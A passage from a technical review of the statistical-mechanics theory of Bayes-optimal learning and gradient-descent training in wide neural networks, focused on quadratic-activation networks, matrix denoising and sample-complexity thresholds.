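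Their proof removes one hidden layer at a time. It builds a family of teachers that changes gradually from the original network into one with a layer fewer, in which a linear map plus Gaussian noise replaces the last nonlinear layer. The task is to show that the free entropy hardly changes along the way. The contributions of single samples cancel because of how the slope and the noise level are chosen. The contributions of pairs of samples are more dangerous, since there are about $n^2$ of them. They stay under control because the responses of a layer to two different inputs remain nearly orthogonal, however deep the layer, and because the largest terms from the nonlinear layer and from its linear replacement cancel. If $m$ is the smallest of the input dimension and the layer widths, the information per sample changes by at most a constant times

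$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac nm}+\frac nm\right).$$

This goes to zero whenever $n$ grows more slowly than $m^{3/2}$, so the reduction to a linear model extends somewhat beyond proportional data. For $m=200$, $m^{3/2}$ is about 2,800 and $m^2$ is 40,000. The theorem does not cover the range between these two scalings. Camilli and colleagues expect the reduction to fail when $n$ is of order $d^2$, again based on the parameter count.

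The theorem requires an odd, smooth activation with bounded first and second derivatives, so it covers tanh but not ReLU. It equates the optimal errors for data from two different teachers, so it does not by itself imply that ridge regression reaches the optimum on the network's data. Cui and colleagues support that claim with a heuristic argument, their simulations, and a rigorous analysis by other researchers that covers some settings.

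### Networks with frozen inner weights

Much of the older theory gets a similar simplification by making the network extremely wide. If $k$ is much larger than $n$, a Bayesian network behaves like kernel regression, which predicts a label by weighting the training labels according to a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. For one hidden layer and inputs of squared length $d$, the similarity is

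$$K(x,x')=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\left(\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}\right)^\ell.$$

For two different random inputs, $x\cdot x'/d$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, so the higher-order terms of the kernel are very small. Such a kernel can in principle represent any order, but it learns them one at a time: the linear part from about $d$ samples, the quadratic part from about $d^2$ and the cubic part from about $d^3$. It cannot use the fact that all the parts come from the same inner weights. For a tanh teacher with $d=200$ and $k=100$, it would need roughly a million samples to start learning the cubic part, although the teacher has only 20,100 parameters.

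The formula also explains why Cui and colleagues found kernel regression to be optimal when $n$ is proportional to $d$. The higher-order terms affect only the diagonal of the kernel matrix, where they add a constant, exactly as a ridge penalty does. If the kernel is more nonlinear than the teacher, this built-in penalty is too strong, and the best extra penalty is negative (about $-0.24$ in one of their examples).

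The random feature model, a finite version of the same idea, draws the inner weights at random, freezes them and trains only the readouts. With $n$ proportional to $d$, it does worse than plain ridge regression, because the random layer distorts a target that is effectively linear. Frozen features remain a disadvantage even with more data. Barbier and colleagues found that, given enough data, the optimal two-layer network with $d=150$, $k=75$ and 11,325 parameters had lower error than a random feature model with about 33,750 units. They started the two-layer network's sampler close to the teacher, so the result shows what the network can achieve, not what training would find.

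Gradient descent also has a wide-network limit in which the kernel stays fixed. In this lazy regime, the weights remain so close to their starting values that a linear approximation in the weights describes training. Shrinking the readouts to order $1/k$, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt k$, avoids the lazy regime. The kernel then adapts to the data even at infinite width, but only because of this scaling.

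### Deep linear networks

Another approach trains all the weights but makes the activations linear. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this case for any training data, with $n$, $d$ and the width in fixed proportion. They averaged over the posterior one layer at a time, starting from the readouts. Each step leaves a problem of the same form with one layer fewer, except that a single number $u$ multiplies the kernel. With one hidden layer, unit-variance weights and a perfect fit to the training data, this number is

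$$u=\frac12\left[1-\frac nk+\sqrt{\left(1-\frac nk\right)^2+4\,\frac nk\,r}\;\right],\qquad r=\frac1n\,y^{\top}K^{-1}y,$$

where $y$ is the list of training labels and $K$ the kernel matrix of the training inputs. The quantity $r$ measures how well the labels suit the kernel, and small values mean a good match.

A product of weight matrices is still one matrix, so a deep linear network can represent only linear functions. On the tanh(2x) teacher it would have the same 16% floor as ridge regression. Its learning is still not trivial, because when $n$ exceeds $k$ the readouts alone cannot fit the data and the hidden weights have to change. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* (2024) connects this physics calculation to rigorous Bayesian statistics and also covers several outputs and convolutional layers.

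### Weak feature learning in nonlinear networks

*A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for $u$ in a network with one nonlinear hidden layer. The only change is that $K$ becomes the kernel for the nonlinear activation. The average prediction is the same as for an infinitely wide network, and the variance of individual posterior samples around it is multiplied by $u$. With $n=2k$, for instance, $r=0.5$ gives $u=0.62$ and $r=2$ gives $u=1.56$, so a finite width helps if the kernel suits the task and hurts if it doesn't. *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) reports that experiments agree very well with this theory.

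These theories have an advantage over the calculation for random teachers because they apply to a given dataset, such as images of handwritten digits, and need no assumption about where the labels come from. They are also consistent with that calculation. If the labels come from a random network of the same architecture, $r$ is close to 1, which makes $u=1$ at any width. The correction then disappears, which matches an optimal error that does not depend on the width.

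Deep networks took longer to analyze. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) approximates the random fluctuations of each layer's kernel by those of a Wishart matrix, the matrix of inner products of Gaussian vectors. This leaves at most one number per hidden layer to determine. The predictions matched sampled networks with 200 units per layer and roughly ten layers, trained on up to about a thousand examples. Errors appeared when the depth and the dataset were both large, and beyond five layers the sampler could get stuck in metastable states.

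This is still a limited kind of feature learning. One number per layer can rescale a kernel, but it can't represent which student unit has aligned with which teacher unit. Convolutional networks do better in the same regime because different image patches can get different weights. Other theories track the whole kernel matrix of each layer, but that matrix has about $n^2/2$ distinct entries. The example network with 20,000 samples would need 200 million order parameters to describe 20,100 weights.

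The derivations also assume that data are scarce. Pacelli and colleagues assume that the network fits its training set exactly, and they justify their Gaussian step only for $n$ up to the order of $d$. With noisy labels, neither condition holds in the interpolation regime. Baglioni and colleagues describe sample sizes that grow faster than $d$ as unexplored and "extremely difficult to study for non-random data".

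## Quadratic activation: the first solved case in the regime

When $n$ is of order $d^2$, a student has enough samples to learn the quadratic part of its target. The simplest network for studying this has only a quadratic part. Maillard and colleagues took one hidden layer with activation $\sigma(x)=x^2$ and all readouts equal to one, so the labels are

$$y=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)^2+\sqrt{\Delta}\,\xi,$$

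where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. They found a formula for the Bayes-optimal error at every $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. To their knowledge it was the first such result for a network of extensive width with as many samples as parameters, up to a constant factor.

### From a network to a matrix

Expanding the squares turns the output into a sum over pairs of inputs $x_ax_b$. The weights enter this sum only through one symmetric $d\times d$ matrix,

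$$S=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_iw_i^{\top}.$$

This is the matrix from the discussion of triangles above, divided by another $\sqrt k$ so that its eigenvalues do not grow with the network. Subtracting the average label, $\sqrt k$, and dividing by $\sqrt\gamma$ leaves, for large $d$,

$$\tilde y=\mathrm{Tr}(ZS)+\sqrt{\Delta/\gamma}\;\xi,\qquad Z=\frac{xx^{\top}-I}{\sqrt d}.$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(ZS)$ is the sum of the entries of $S$, each multiplied by the matching entry of $Z$. Since $Z$ is a known function of the input, each sample gives one noisy linear measurement of $S$. Learning the network is then a linear regression, with 20,100 unknowns when $d=200$.

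The unknowns are not free, however. As the weights vary, $S$ ranges over all matrices with no negative eigenvalues and at most $k$ nonzero ones, as Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*. The network's width matters only because it limits the rank of $S$. In the example network, $k=100$, so half of the 200 eigenvalues are zero, and a good student network uses this fact.

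Maillard and colleagues placed the noise inside each hidden unit, before the squaring. For large networks, noise of variance $\Delta_{\mathrm{in}}$ inside the units acts like label noise of variance $\Delta=2\Delta_{\mathrm{in}}(2+\Delta_{\mathrm{in}})$.

### Why the weights stay hidden

If the weight vectors are the rows of a matrix $W$, the network's output is proportional to the squared length of $Wx$. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so $W$ and $QW$ give the same function for any rotation $Q$ of the hidden units. With two units, for example, replacing $w_1$ with $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $w_2$ with $(w_2-w_1)/\sqrt2$ leaves $(w_1\cdot x)^2+(w_2\cdot x)^2$ unchanged.

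No amount of data can distinguish between such networks. The Gaussian prior on the weights has no preferred direction either, so the posterior gives all rotated versions the same probability. A student drawn from the posterior can reproduce the teacher's function perfectly while each of its units is a random mixture of all the teacher's units, with zero average overlap with any one of them. The units of a quadratic network therefore never specialise, and only $S$ can be learned. Specialisation is possible in a committee machine because the student can only renumber its units without changing the function.

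### Replacing the measurements by Gaussian ones

The measurement matrix $Z$ is hard to analyse because its 20,100 distinct entries are all computed from the same 200 numbers. Maillard and colleagues replaced it with a symmetric matrix $G$ of independent Gaussian entries with the same variances ($1/d$ off the diagonal and $2/d$ on it). The distribution of $G$ is called the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble.

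The reason that the swap should be harmless is clearest in coordinates along the eigenvectors of $S$. Gaussian inputs look the same in any rotated coordinates, so if $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues,

$$\mathrm{Tr}(ZS)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j\,(x_j^2-1).$$

This is a sum of many independent terms, and if no eigenvalue dominates, the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian. Its variance is twice the average of $\lambda_j^2$, as for $\mathrm{Tr}(GS)$. The argument needs a wide network. With a single hidden unit, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, and the label is the square of one Gaussian number, which is far from Gaussian.

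The calculation covers one fixed $S$, but the posterior involves a population of candidate matrices that depend on the data. Cui and colleagues had warned that existing theorems of this type no longer hold once $n$ grows faster than $d$ and would have to be extended. Maillard and colleagues therefore conjectured that the swap leaves the free entropy unchanged to leading order.

### All the data as one noisy copy

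With Gaussian measurements, the whole dataset is worth a single noisy copy of $S$. Suppose the student has an estimate of $S$ whose test error, label noise included, is $E$. It can multiply each training residual by that sample's measurement matrix, add up the results, and use the sum to correct its estimate. With the right scaling, and an adjustment for using the same samples repeatedly, the corrected matrix behaves like

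$$Y=S+\sqrt t\,\Xi,\qquad t=\frac{E}{4\alpha\gamma},$$

where $\Xi$ is a fresh matrix of the same Gaussian kind as $G$. Recovering $S$ from $Y$ is the matrix denoising problem. Let $F(t)$ be the lowest possible average of $\frac1d\sum_{ab}(S_{ab}-\hat S_{ab})^2$ for an estimate $\hat S$ based on $Y$. The new test error is then

$$E=\Delta+2\gamma F(t).$$

A smaller test error gives a less noisy copy, which allows an even smaller test error. The Bayes-optimal error satisfies both relations. In the example network with 10,000 noiseless samples, $\alpha=0.25$ and $\gamma=0.5$. A student that always predicts the mean output has $E=2$, the variance of the teacher's output, which gives $t=4$. Both relations hold at $t\approx1$, where $E\approx0.5$.

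The free entropy has the same structure as the formula for the committee machine, except that the term for the $k$ weights attached to one input becomes a term for denoising a whole matrix. Maillard and colleagues reached it by the replica method and also by a chain of three statements. The first is the Gaussian replacement, and the second extends the known free entropy of linear models with Gaussian data to an unknown that is a random matrix. They left both as conjectures and proved only the third, the free entropy of matrix denoising.

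### Denoising by eigenvalues

Gaussian weights make $S$ rotationally invariant, which means that its eigenvectors are equally likely to point in any direction. The only information about them is in $Y$, so the best estimate keeps the eigenvectors of $Y$ and changes only the eigenvalues. Physicists had worked out the optimal change by 2016. If $\mu_t$ is the density of the eigenvalues of $Y$, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes

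$$\lambda-2t\,h(\lambda),\qquad h(\lambda)=\mathrm{P.V.}\!\int\frac{\mu_t(u)}{\lambda-u}\,du,$$

where P.V. means that the integral leaves out a vanishing symmetric interval around $u=\lambda$.

Adding noise spreads eigenvalues apart, and this rule pulls them back. For example, if $S$ were zero, $Y$ would be pure noise, and its eigenvalues would follow a semicircular density between $-2\sqrt t$ and $2\sqrt t$. For that density $h(\lambda)=\lambda/(2t)$, so the rule correctly sends every eigenvalue to zero.

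The eigenvalue density also captures all the correlations that the earlier calculations could not handle. Summing $S_{ab}S_{bc}S_{ca}$ over all triangles gives the sum of the cubed eigenvalues, and longer loops give sums of higher powers.

### The HCIZ integral

The free entropy of denoising requires an integral over every matrix that $S$ might have been, weighted by how well each matches $Y$. Splitting each candidate into eigenvalues and eigenvectors leaves two problems. The eigenvalues are easy, because by the Nishimori identity a matrix drawn from the posterior has the same eigenvalue density as the true $S$. The integral over the eigenvectors is the HCIZ integral,

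$$\int dO\,\exp\left\{\frac{d}{2t}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(O\,S\,O^{\top}Y\right)\right\},$$

where $O$ runs over all rotations in $d$ dimensions.

No general closed form is known for this. According to *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016), an exact formula exists for complex (unitary) rotations at every matrix size, but explicit results for very large matrices are scarce. Bun, Bouchaud and colleagues call even the large-size limit "highly nontrivial" in *Instanton Approach to Large N Harish-Chandra-Itzykson-Zuber Integrals* (2014).

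Denoising is one of the few exceptions. A 2002 theorem by Guionnet and Zeitouni relates the integral to a probability: add Gaussian noise to a matrix with the eigenvalues of $S$, and ask how likely the result is to have the eigenvalues of $Y$. For two unrelated matrices this probability is exponentially small in $d^2$, and finding the exponent is the hard part. But here $Y$ really is $S$ plus Gaussian noise. Its eigenvalues are the typical outcome, so the exponent is zero. As $d$ grows, $2/d^2$ times the logarithm of the integral tends to

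$$\frac1t\int x^2\mu_0(x)\,dx-\Sigma(\mu_t)+\frac12\ln t-\frac14,\qquad \Sigma(\mu)=\iint\ln|x-y|\,\mu(x)\mu(y)\,dx\,dy,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the eigenvalue density of $S$. The average over rotations has disappeared, and only two eigenvalue densities remain. To find the error one differentiates with respect to $t$, and the derivative of $\Sigma(\mu_t)$ is $\frac{2\pi^2}{3}\int\mu_t(y)^3dy$. This gives the denoising error

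$$F(t)=t-\frac{4\pi^2t^2}{3}\int\mu_t(y)^3\,dy.$$

### The optimal error

Let $\varepsilon$ be the Bayes-optimal error above the label noise, as a share of the variance of the teacher's output. Combining the relations above gives

$$\varepsilon=2\alpha\gamma t-\frac{\Delta}{2},\qquad 1-2\alpha+\frac{\Delta}{2\gamma t}=\frac{4\pi^2t}{3}\int\mu_t(y)^3\,dy.$$

One solves the right-hand equation for the effective noise level $t$ and puts the result into the left-hand one. The density $\mu_t$ comes from a cubic equation. For each real $y$, let $g$ be the solution with positive imaginary part of

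$$y=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+g}-\frac1g-t\,g.$$

Then $\mu_t(y)$ is the imaginary part of $g$ divided by $\pi$, or zero if all solutions are real. In random matrix theory, $\mu_t$ is the free convolution of the Marchenko–Pastur density (the eigenvalue density of $S$) with a semicircle of variance $t$. The whole system takes little time to solve on a laptop, and $d$ appears in it only through $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.

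For $d=200$, $k=100$ and noiseless labels, the formula gives the errors in the middle column:

| Samples | Best possible student | Linear regression on products of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 63% | 75% |
| 10,000 | about 25% | 50% |
| 15,000 | 0% | 25% |
| 20,000 | 0% | 0% |

The last column is for a student that fits the entries of $S$ by regression, using their average but ignoring the rank. Its error is $1-2\alpha$. The formula gives the same error when $\gamma$ is very large, because the matrix of a very wide network has no structure left to exploit.

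In the opposite limit of small $\gamma$, the natural variable is the number of samples per weight, $a=\alpha/\gamma$. With noiseless labels, no student learns anything about the quadratic part for $a$ below $1/2$, and the error is $4a(1-a)$ for $a$ between $1/2$ and $1$. The denoising picture explains this threshold. The nonzero eigenvalues of $S$ are all close to $1/\gamma$ and stand out from the noise in $Y$ only if $1/\gamma$ exceeds $\sqrt t$. Before any learning, $t=1/(2a\gamma^2)$, so the condition is $a>1/2$. Label noise raises the threshold to $\frac12(1+\Delta/2)$.

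Maillard and colleagues obtained the same noiseless curve from the formula for a fixed number $k$ of hidden units by taking $d$ to infinity first and then $k$. The narrow and extensive-width theories therefore agree in this limit, as they should, for this activation.

### How many samples recover the function

With noiseless labels, the error falls continuously and reaches zero at

$$\alpha=\gamma-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\quad\text{for }\gamma\le1,\qquad \alpha=\frac12\quad\text{for }\gamma\ge1.$$

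This follows from letting $t$ go to zero in the equation above. For $\gamma<1$, a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the eigenvalues of $S$ are exactly zero, and a little noise spreads them into a narrow semicircle. Its height grows as $1/\sqrt t$, so only the semicircle contributes to $t\int\mu_t^3$ in the limit, and the right-hand side tends to $(1-\gamma)^2$. Setting this equal to $1-2\alpha$ gives the threshold. For $\gamma>1$ there are no zero eigenvalues, so the right-hand side tends to zero and $\alpha$ must be $1/2$.

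For $d=200$ and $k=100$ the threshold is $0.375\times40{,}000=15{,}000$ samples, although the network has 20,000 inner weights. The threshold is lower because rotating the hidden units doesn't change the function, and a rotation of 100 units has $100\times99/2=4{,}950$ angles. This leaves $20{,}000-4{,}950=15{,}050$ free parameters, the dimension of the set of symmetric $200\times200$ matrices of rank 100. The threshold formula omits the extra 50 because it describes the large-$d$ limit. At widths above $d$, extra hidden units add weights but no new functions, so the count stays at the $d(d+1)/2=20{,}100$ entries of a symmetric matrix. For this wide case, Gamarnik and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that this many samples are enough.

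One equation per unknown is the fewest we could hope to need, and nonlinear problems such as the committee machine often require more in practice.

### An algorithm that reaches the optimum

Maillard and colleagues turned the denoising picture into an algorithm, GAMP-RIE. The name combines generalised approximate message passing with the rotationally invariant estimator, the eigenvalue rule above. Starting from a random guess for $S$, each round

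1. predicts every training label from the current estimate, with the usual message-passing correction;
2. multiplies each residual by its measurement matrix $Z$ and adds the scaled sum to the estimate, which gives a noisy copy of $S$, and works out the noise level $t$ from the size of the residuals;
3. diagonalises this copy and applies $\lambda\mapsto\lambda-2t\,h(\lambda)$ to its eigenvalues.

State evolution for this algorithm applies the two relations between $E$ and $t$ in turn. At every setting Maillard and colleagues examined numerically, the relations had only one common solution, so the algorithm must reach the Bayes-optimal error. They did not prove this for all $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. They also ran the algorithm with $\gamma=0.5$ at $d=100$ and $d=200$, on noiseless labels and on labels with noise equal to about 13% of the output variance. In both cases, the average error over eight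 runs closely followed the theoretical curve.

A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore reach the optimum, even though the loss is non-convex in the student's weights. This is harder for a network with one squared unit, where message passing needs about $1.13d$ noiseless samples although $d$ are enough in principle. Wide quadratic networks are easier than committee machines, probably in part because they lack specialisation.

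State evolution was only conjectured to hold for the real measurement matrices, because the algorithm uses the same matrices in every round and their entries depend on each other. Nguyen, Lu and Sen (2026), in *Quantitative Universality of Approximate Message Passing for Rank-One Quadratic Sensing*, proved that it holds for a class of smooth eigenvalue rules. They swapped the measurement matrices for Gaussian ones one sample at a time and tracked how each swap affected all later rounds. After any fixed number of rounds, the error and the other summary quantities differ between the real and Gaussian matrices by order $1/\sqrt d$. The theorem requires the rule and its first four derivatives to be bounded. The optimal rule grows with $\lambda$ and has infinite slope at the edges of the eigenvalue density, so it would have to be smoothed and capped to qualify.

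### The proof

The error formula itself became a theorem in 2025. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, proved the limits of the free entropy and the Bayes-optimal error for a general problem, the recovery of a rotationally invariant matrix from linear measurements, and then derived the network result from it. The proof follows the three-part outline but fills the gaps with different tools:

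- To justify the Gaussian replacement, they rotated each measurement matrix gradually into a Gaussian one, as $\cos(s)\,Z+\sin(s)\,G$ with $s$ running from 0 to $\pi/2$, and showed that the free entropy does not change along the way in the limit.
- To separate the label term from the matrix term, they adapted the interpolation used for the committee machine. The new difficulty is that the entries of $S$ are dependent. They controlled the fluctuations with an inequality that bounds the variance of any smooth function of $S$ by its sensitivity to the eigenvalues.
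- For the denoising problem that remains, they relied on existing theorems.

A further interpolation shows that the network, with its noise inside the hidden units, has the same limiting error as the matrix problem.

The theorem holds for Gaussian weights, for all $\alpha$ outside a countable set, and for any $\gamma$ except exactly 1, where the inequality fails. Xu and colleagues expect that exception to be an artefact of their method. The theorem also requires some noise, both inside the units and on the label, whereas the recovery threshold concerns noiseless labels. It still implies that recovery is possible above the threshold, because a student with clean labels can add a little noise to them. The theorem's bound on the student's error then shrinks to zero with the added noise. This argument does not show that fewer samples are insufficient. For $\gamma<1$, that claim rests on the parameter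 count and the unproved noiseless formula.

The result also settles part of the challenge that Cui and colleagues set. Xu and colleagues confirmed that order $d^2$ samples are enough for every target that is a quadratic polynomial with a rotationally invariant matrix, since the constant and linear parts need far fewer.

### What depends on the square

Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. If the teacher's readouts are random instead of all equal to one, each term $w_iw_i^{\top}$ in $S$ is multiplied by its readout. Maillard and colleagues showed, by the same non-rigorous argument, that this changes only the eigenvalue density $\mu_0$ in the formula. They also expected the result to hold for non-Gaussian inner weights with the same mean and variance. That would follow from Guilhem Semerjian's conjecture about matrix denoising, which they acknowledged is under debate.

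The solution does not carry over directly to a cubic activation, which turns the labels into linear measurements of a three-dimensional array, $\frac1k\sum_i w_i\otimes w_i\otimes w_i$. This array has no eigenvalue decomposition of the kind used here. Maillard and colleagues identified two missing results: a Gaussian replacement theorem for such measurements, and a theory of denoising for arrays of this type whose rank grows with $d$. Cubic terms also remove the freedom to rotate the hidden units, so the eigenvalues of one matrix are no longer enough.

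## Training a quadratic network by minimising a loss

GAMP-RIE, the algorithm that reaches the optimal error, needs the teacher's width, the distribution of its weights and the noise level as inputs. Most people train a network without any of these, by adjusting its weights until the training error is small. Because the optimal error of a quadratic network is known, one can measure how much higher the error is when the network is trained this way.

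### Gradient descent from random starts

Maillard and colleagues made the comparison at $\gamma=0.5$, with 100 and 200 inputs. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, and its initial weights came from the same Gaussian distribution. With noiseless labels, a single run ended at about twice the optimal error, and averaging over 64 starts removed almost all of the excess error. Posterior samples behave in the same way, so Maillard and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent samples the posterior in this model.

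The informal argument for the conjecture can't be the whole explanation. It starts from the fact that every student that fits noiseless labels agrees with the teacher on the $n$ measured combinations of the entries of $S$. Different runs can therefore differ only in the unmeasured part, and averaging over starts should set that part to zero, since the data contain no information about it. But linear regression on products of inputs also leaves the unmeasured part at its average value, and in the example network it has an error of 50% at 10,000 samples, where the optimum is about 25%. If the averaged runs match the optimum, they must recover some of the unmeasured part too. That is possible because $S$ has limited rank and no negative eigenvalues, but nobody has proved that gradient descent uses these constraints optimally.

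When Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) trained students on noiseless labels in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, the final error also depended strongly on the variance of the starting weights. So if gradient descent does sample the posterior, it does so only from suitable starting weights.

With label noise of about 9% of the output variance, the averaged runs were nearly optimal only for small $\alpha$. From $\alpha\approx0.3$ onwards, every start led to the same function, so averaging did not reduce the error, which stayed above the optimum. This is probably because the training loss then has a single best function, which partly fits the noise, whereas the posterior still contains many networks that fit the labels about as well as the noise allows. Penalising large weights did not close the gap either.

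### Full width makes the problem convex

The penalised training loss is the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly what minimising this loss achieves when the student has at least as many hidden units as inputs, while the teacher may be narrower, with $k^*=\gamma^*d$ units.

As before, the weights matter only through one matrix. Student and teacher now differ in width, so it is convenient to scale the matrix as

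$$M=\frac{1}{\sqrt{kd}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_iw_i^{\top},$$

which makes the output, after centring, $\mathrm{Tr}(ZM)$ for any width. The total squared length of the weights is $\sqrt{kd}$ times the trace of $M$, so training minimises

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\left(y_\mu-\mathrm{Tr}(Z_\mu M)\right)^2+\lambda\sqrt{kd}\;\mathrm{Tr}\,M$$

over all matrices $M$ that have no negative eigenvalues and at most $k$ nonzero ones.

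The trace of such a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, which is also its nuclear norm. Penalising the nuclear norm is a standard way to find low-rank matrices, because it pushes small eigenvalues to exactly zero. An ordinary penalty on the weights therefore favours functions that a narrower network could compute.

If $k\ge d$, the limit on the number of nonzero eigenvalues has no effect. The problem is then convex in the matrix, because the average of two allowed matrices is allowed and its loss is at most the average of their losses. The loss is not convex in the weights, but an earlier theorem shows that every local minimum is global, so gradient descent minimises the loss if it converges to a local minimum.

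Erba and colleagues proved a formula for that minimum when $n$ is proportional to $d^2$ and $\lambda>0$. For large $d$, the eigenvalues of the trained matrix are those of

$$\hat M=\left(M^*+\delta\,G-q\,I\right)^{+},$$

where $M^*$ is the teacher's matrix, $G$ is a Gaussian noise matrix and the plus sign sets negative eigenvalues to zero. With $q=0.5$, for example, eigenvalues of 2, 0.7, 0.3 and $-0.4$ in the noisy copy become 1.5, 0.2, 0 and 0.

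The noise level is the one from the Bayes-optimal calculation in a different scaling, $\delta^2=E/(4\alpha)$, where $E$ is the test error including label noise. Rewritten slightly, the rest of the formula is

$$q=\frac{\sqrt{\gamma}\,\lambda}{4\alpha r},\qquad r=1-\frac1\alpha\int_q^{\infty}(x-q)\,h(x)\,\mu(x)\,dx,$$

with $\mu$ the eigenvalue density of $M^*+\delta G$ and $h$ the same principal-value integral as in the denoising rule. The number $r$ has a simple meaning, because the training error equals $r^2E$. One can read $n(1-r)$ as the effective number of parameters that the student has fitted. When it reaches $n$, the training error is zero.

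Loss minimisation and the optimal method both clean up a noisy copy of the teacher's matrix. The optimal rule moves each eigenvalue by an amount that depends on the whole eigenvalue density, whereas the penalty subtracts the same $q$ from every eigenvalue. This cruder rule also leads to a larger error $E$, which makes the copy noisier.

The student's width enters the formula only through $\sqrt\gamma\,\lambda$. With 200 inputs, a student with 2,000 hidden units reaches the same test error as one with 200 if its penalty is $\sqrt{10}$ times weaker, although it has 400,000 weights instead of 40,000. In simulations with $\gamma^*=0.2$, the error of gradient descent at $d=300$ followed the formula closely, even where the error was very small. The results of a general-purpose convex solver already agreed with the formula at $d=50$.

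### Following the weights during training

The convex argument fails for students narrower than $d$. Martin and colleagues studied that case using gradient descent in the limit of very small steps (gradient flow). Their student and teacher both have widths proportional to $d$, and $n$ is proportional to $d^2$.

Collect the student's weight vectors in a $d\times k$ matrix $W$, scaled so that $M=WW^{\top}$. With unlimited data, and with time and the penalty suitably rescaled, training follows

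$$\frac{dW}{dt}=2\,(M^*-M)\,W-2\lambda W,$$

which pulls $M$ towards the teacher's matrix while the penalty shrinks it. For $n=\alpha d^2$ samples, they derived

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=2\left[\int_0^t R(t,t')\left(M^*+N(t')-M(t')\right)dt'\right]W(t)-2\lambda W(t).$$

The student now learns from a version of the teacher's matrix corrupted by Gaussian noise $N(t)$, whose variance at each moment is the current test error divided by $4\alpha$. The dynamics also have a memory $R(t,t')$, because training reuses the same samples at every step and the student has already adapted to them. The noise and the memory both depend on the typical behaviour of $W$, so one has to solve for all three together.

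These equations still contain a matrix with $kd$ entries. For a fixed number of hidden units, a small table of overlaps is enough to follow training, but Martin and colleagues believe that no such reduction exists at extensive width. The late stage of training is simpler. They assumed that the memory eventually becomes short and that the noise settles to a fixed matrix $\delta G$. Training then follows

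$$\frac{dW}{dt}=2r\left(M^*+\delta G-M\right)W-2\lambda W,$$

where $r$ is the total weight of the memory. This is an Oja flow, an equation from the 1980s for finding the principal components of a matrix. From almost every start it ends at the $k$ largest positive eigenvalues of $M^*+\delta G-(\lambda/r)I$. For $k\ge d$ the result is exactly the formula of Erba and colleagues. For a narrower student, the only change is that the integral for $r$ stops at the $k$-th largest eigenvalue.

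The derivation uses path integrals from physics and is not a proof. It also replaces the measurement matrices with Gaussian ones throughout training. Earlier theorems justify this replacement for the optimal error and for the minimum of a convex loss, but not for a training trajectory. In simulations with $d=100$, the test error, the training loss and the eigenvalues of the trained matrix agreed very well with the formula, for both narrow and wide students.

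The analysis led to several findings about training:

- A student does not need full width to behave as if it had it. Once $k$ reaches the rank of the full-width solution, more units change nothing. Stronger penalties lower this rank, and label noise tends to raise it.
- Wider students converge faster. In the simplified flow, the squared distance to the final matrix shrinks as $t^{-3}$ above that width and only as $t^{-1}$ below it. Martin and colleagues proved these rates for the Oja flow, up to the assumption of a Gaussian start.
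- The test error can rise late in training. In simulations it passed through a minimum and then increased, slightly without label noise and more strongly with it.
- Double descent appears when the labels are noisy enough. With $\gamma=0.4$, $\gamma^*=0.3$ and a weak penalty, noise of about 6% of the output variance made the final error rise and fall again as samples were added. Noise half as strong did not.

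For students too narrow for the full-width solution, it is less clear whether gradient flow finds the best weights. Martin and colleagues also analysed training with random noise added to each step and reduced to zero at the end. They calculated the same final matrix as without noise. This kind of training concentrates on global minima as the noise vanishes, so the agreement suggests that gradient flow also finds one, under similar unproved assumptions.

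### How much data a wide student needs

If the labels contain no noise and the penalty shrinks to zero after training has converged, the test error reaches zero at a finite number of samples. The formulas of Martin and colleagues give that number for any student at least as wide as the teacher. In the example with $d=200$ and a teacher of 100 units, the optimal method needs 15,000 samples, and the table shows how many training needs.

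| Student's hidden units | Vanishing penalty | No penalty (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 120 | about 16,700 | 16,800 |
| 150 or more | about 16,900 | 17,500 |

A student as wide as the teacher needs no extra samples, and extra width raises the number needed by at most 13% with a vanishing penalty. The number stops rising at about 141 units, the rank of the full-width solution at this point. Training therefore takes little extra data when the teacher's width is unknown.

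Compared with the optimal method, the full-width student needs relatively more samples when the teacher is narrow. As $\gamma^*$ goes to zero, the full-width formula gives about three samples per teacher weight, compared with one for the optimal method. With noiseless labels from a very narrow teacher, a full-width student has many exact fits until $n=d^2/4$, or 10,000 samples at $d=200$. A teacher with 5 units has 1,000 weights, so roughly 3,000 samples should be enough. Most of the exact fits at that point are wrong, but the penalty selects the right one.

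The last column is a conjecture based on simulations. The number of samples needed without a penalty is the smaller of two thresholds. One is the number of free parameters in the student's matrix, $\gamma-\gamma^2/2$ in units of $d^2$. The other is the number of samples above which the minimum that training reaches is isolated. In the simulations, the starting weights did not affect the outcome above this second threshold, even with noisy labels. Below it they do, and no formula for the error exists.

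### Width as a form of regularisation

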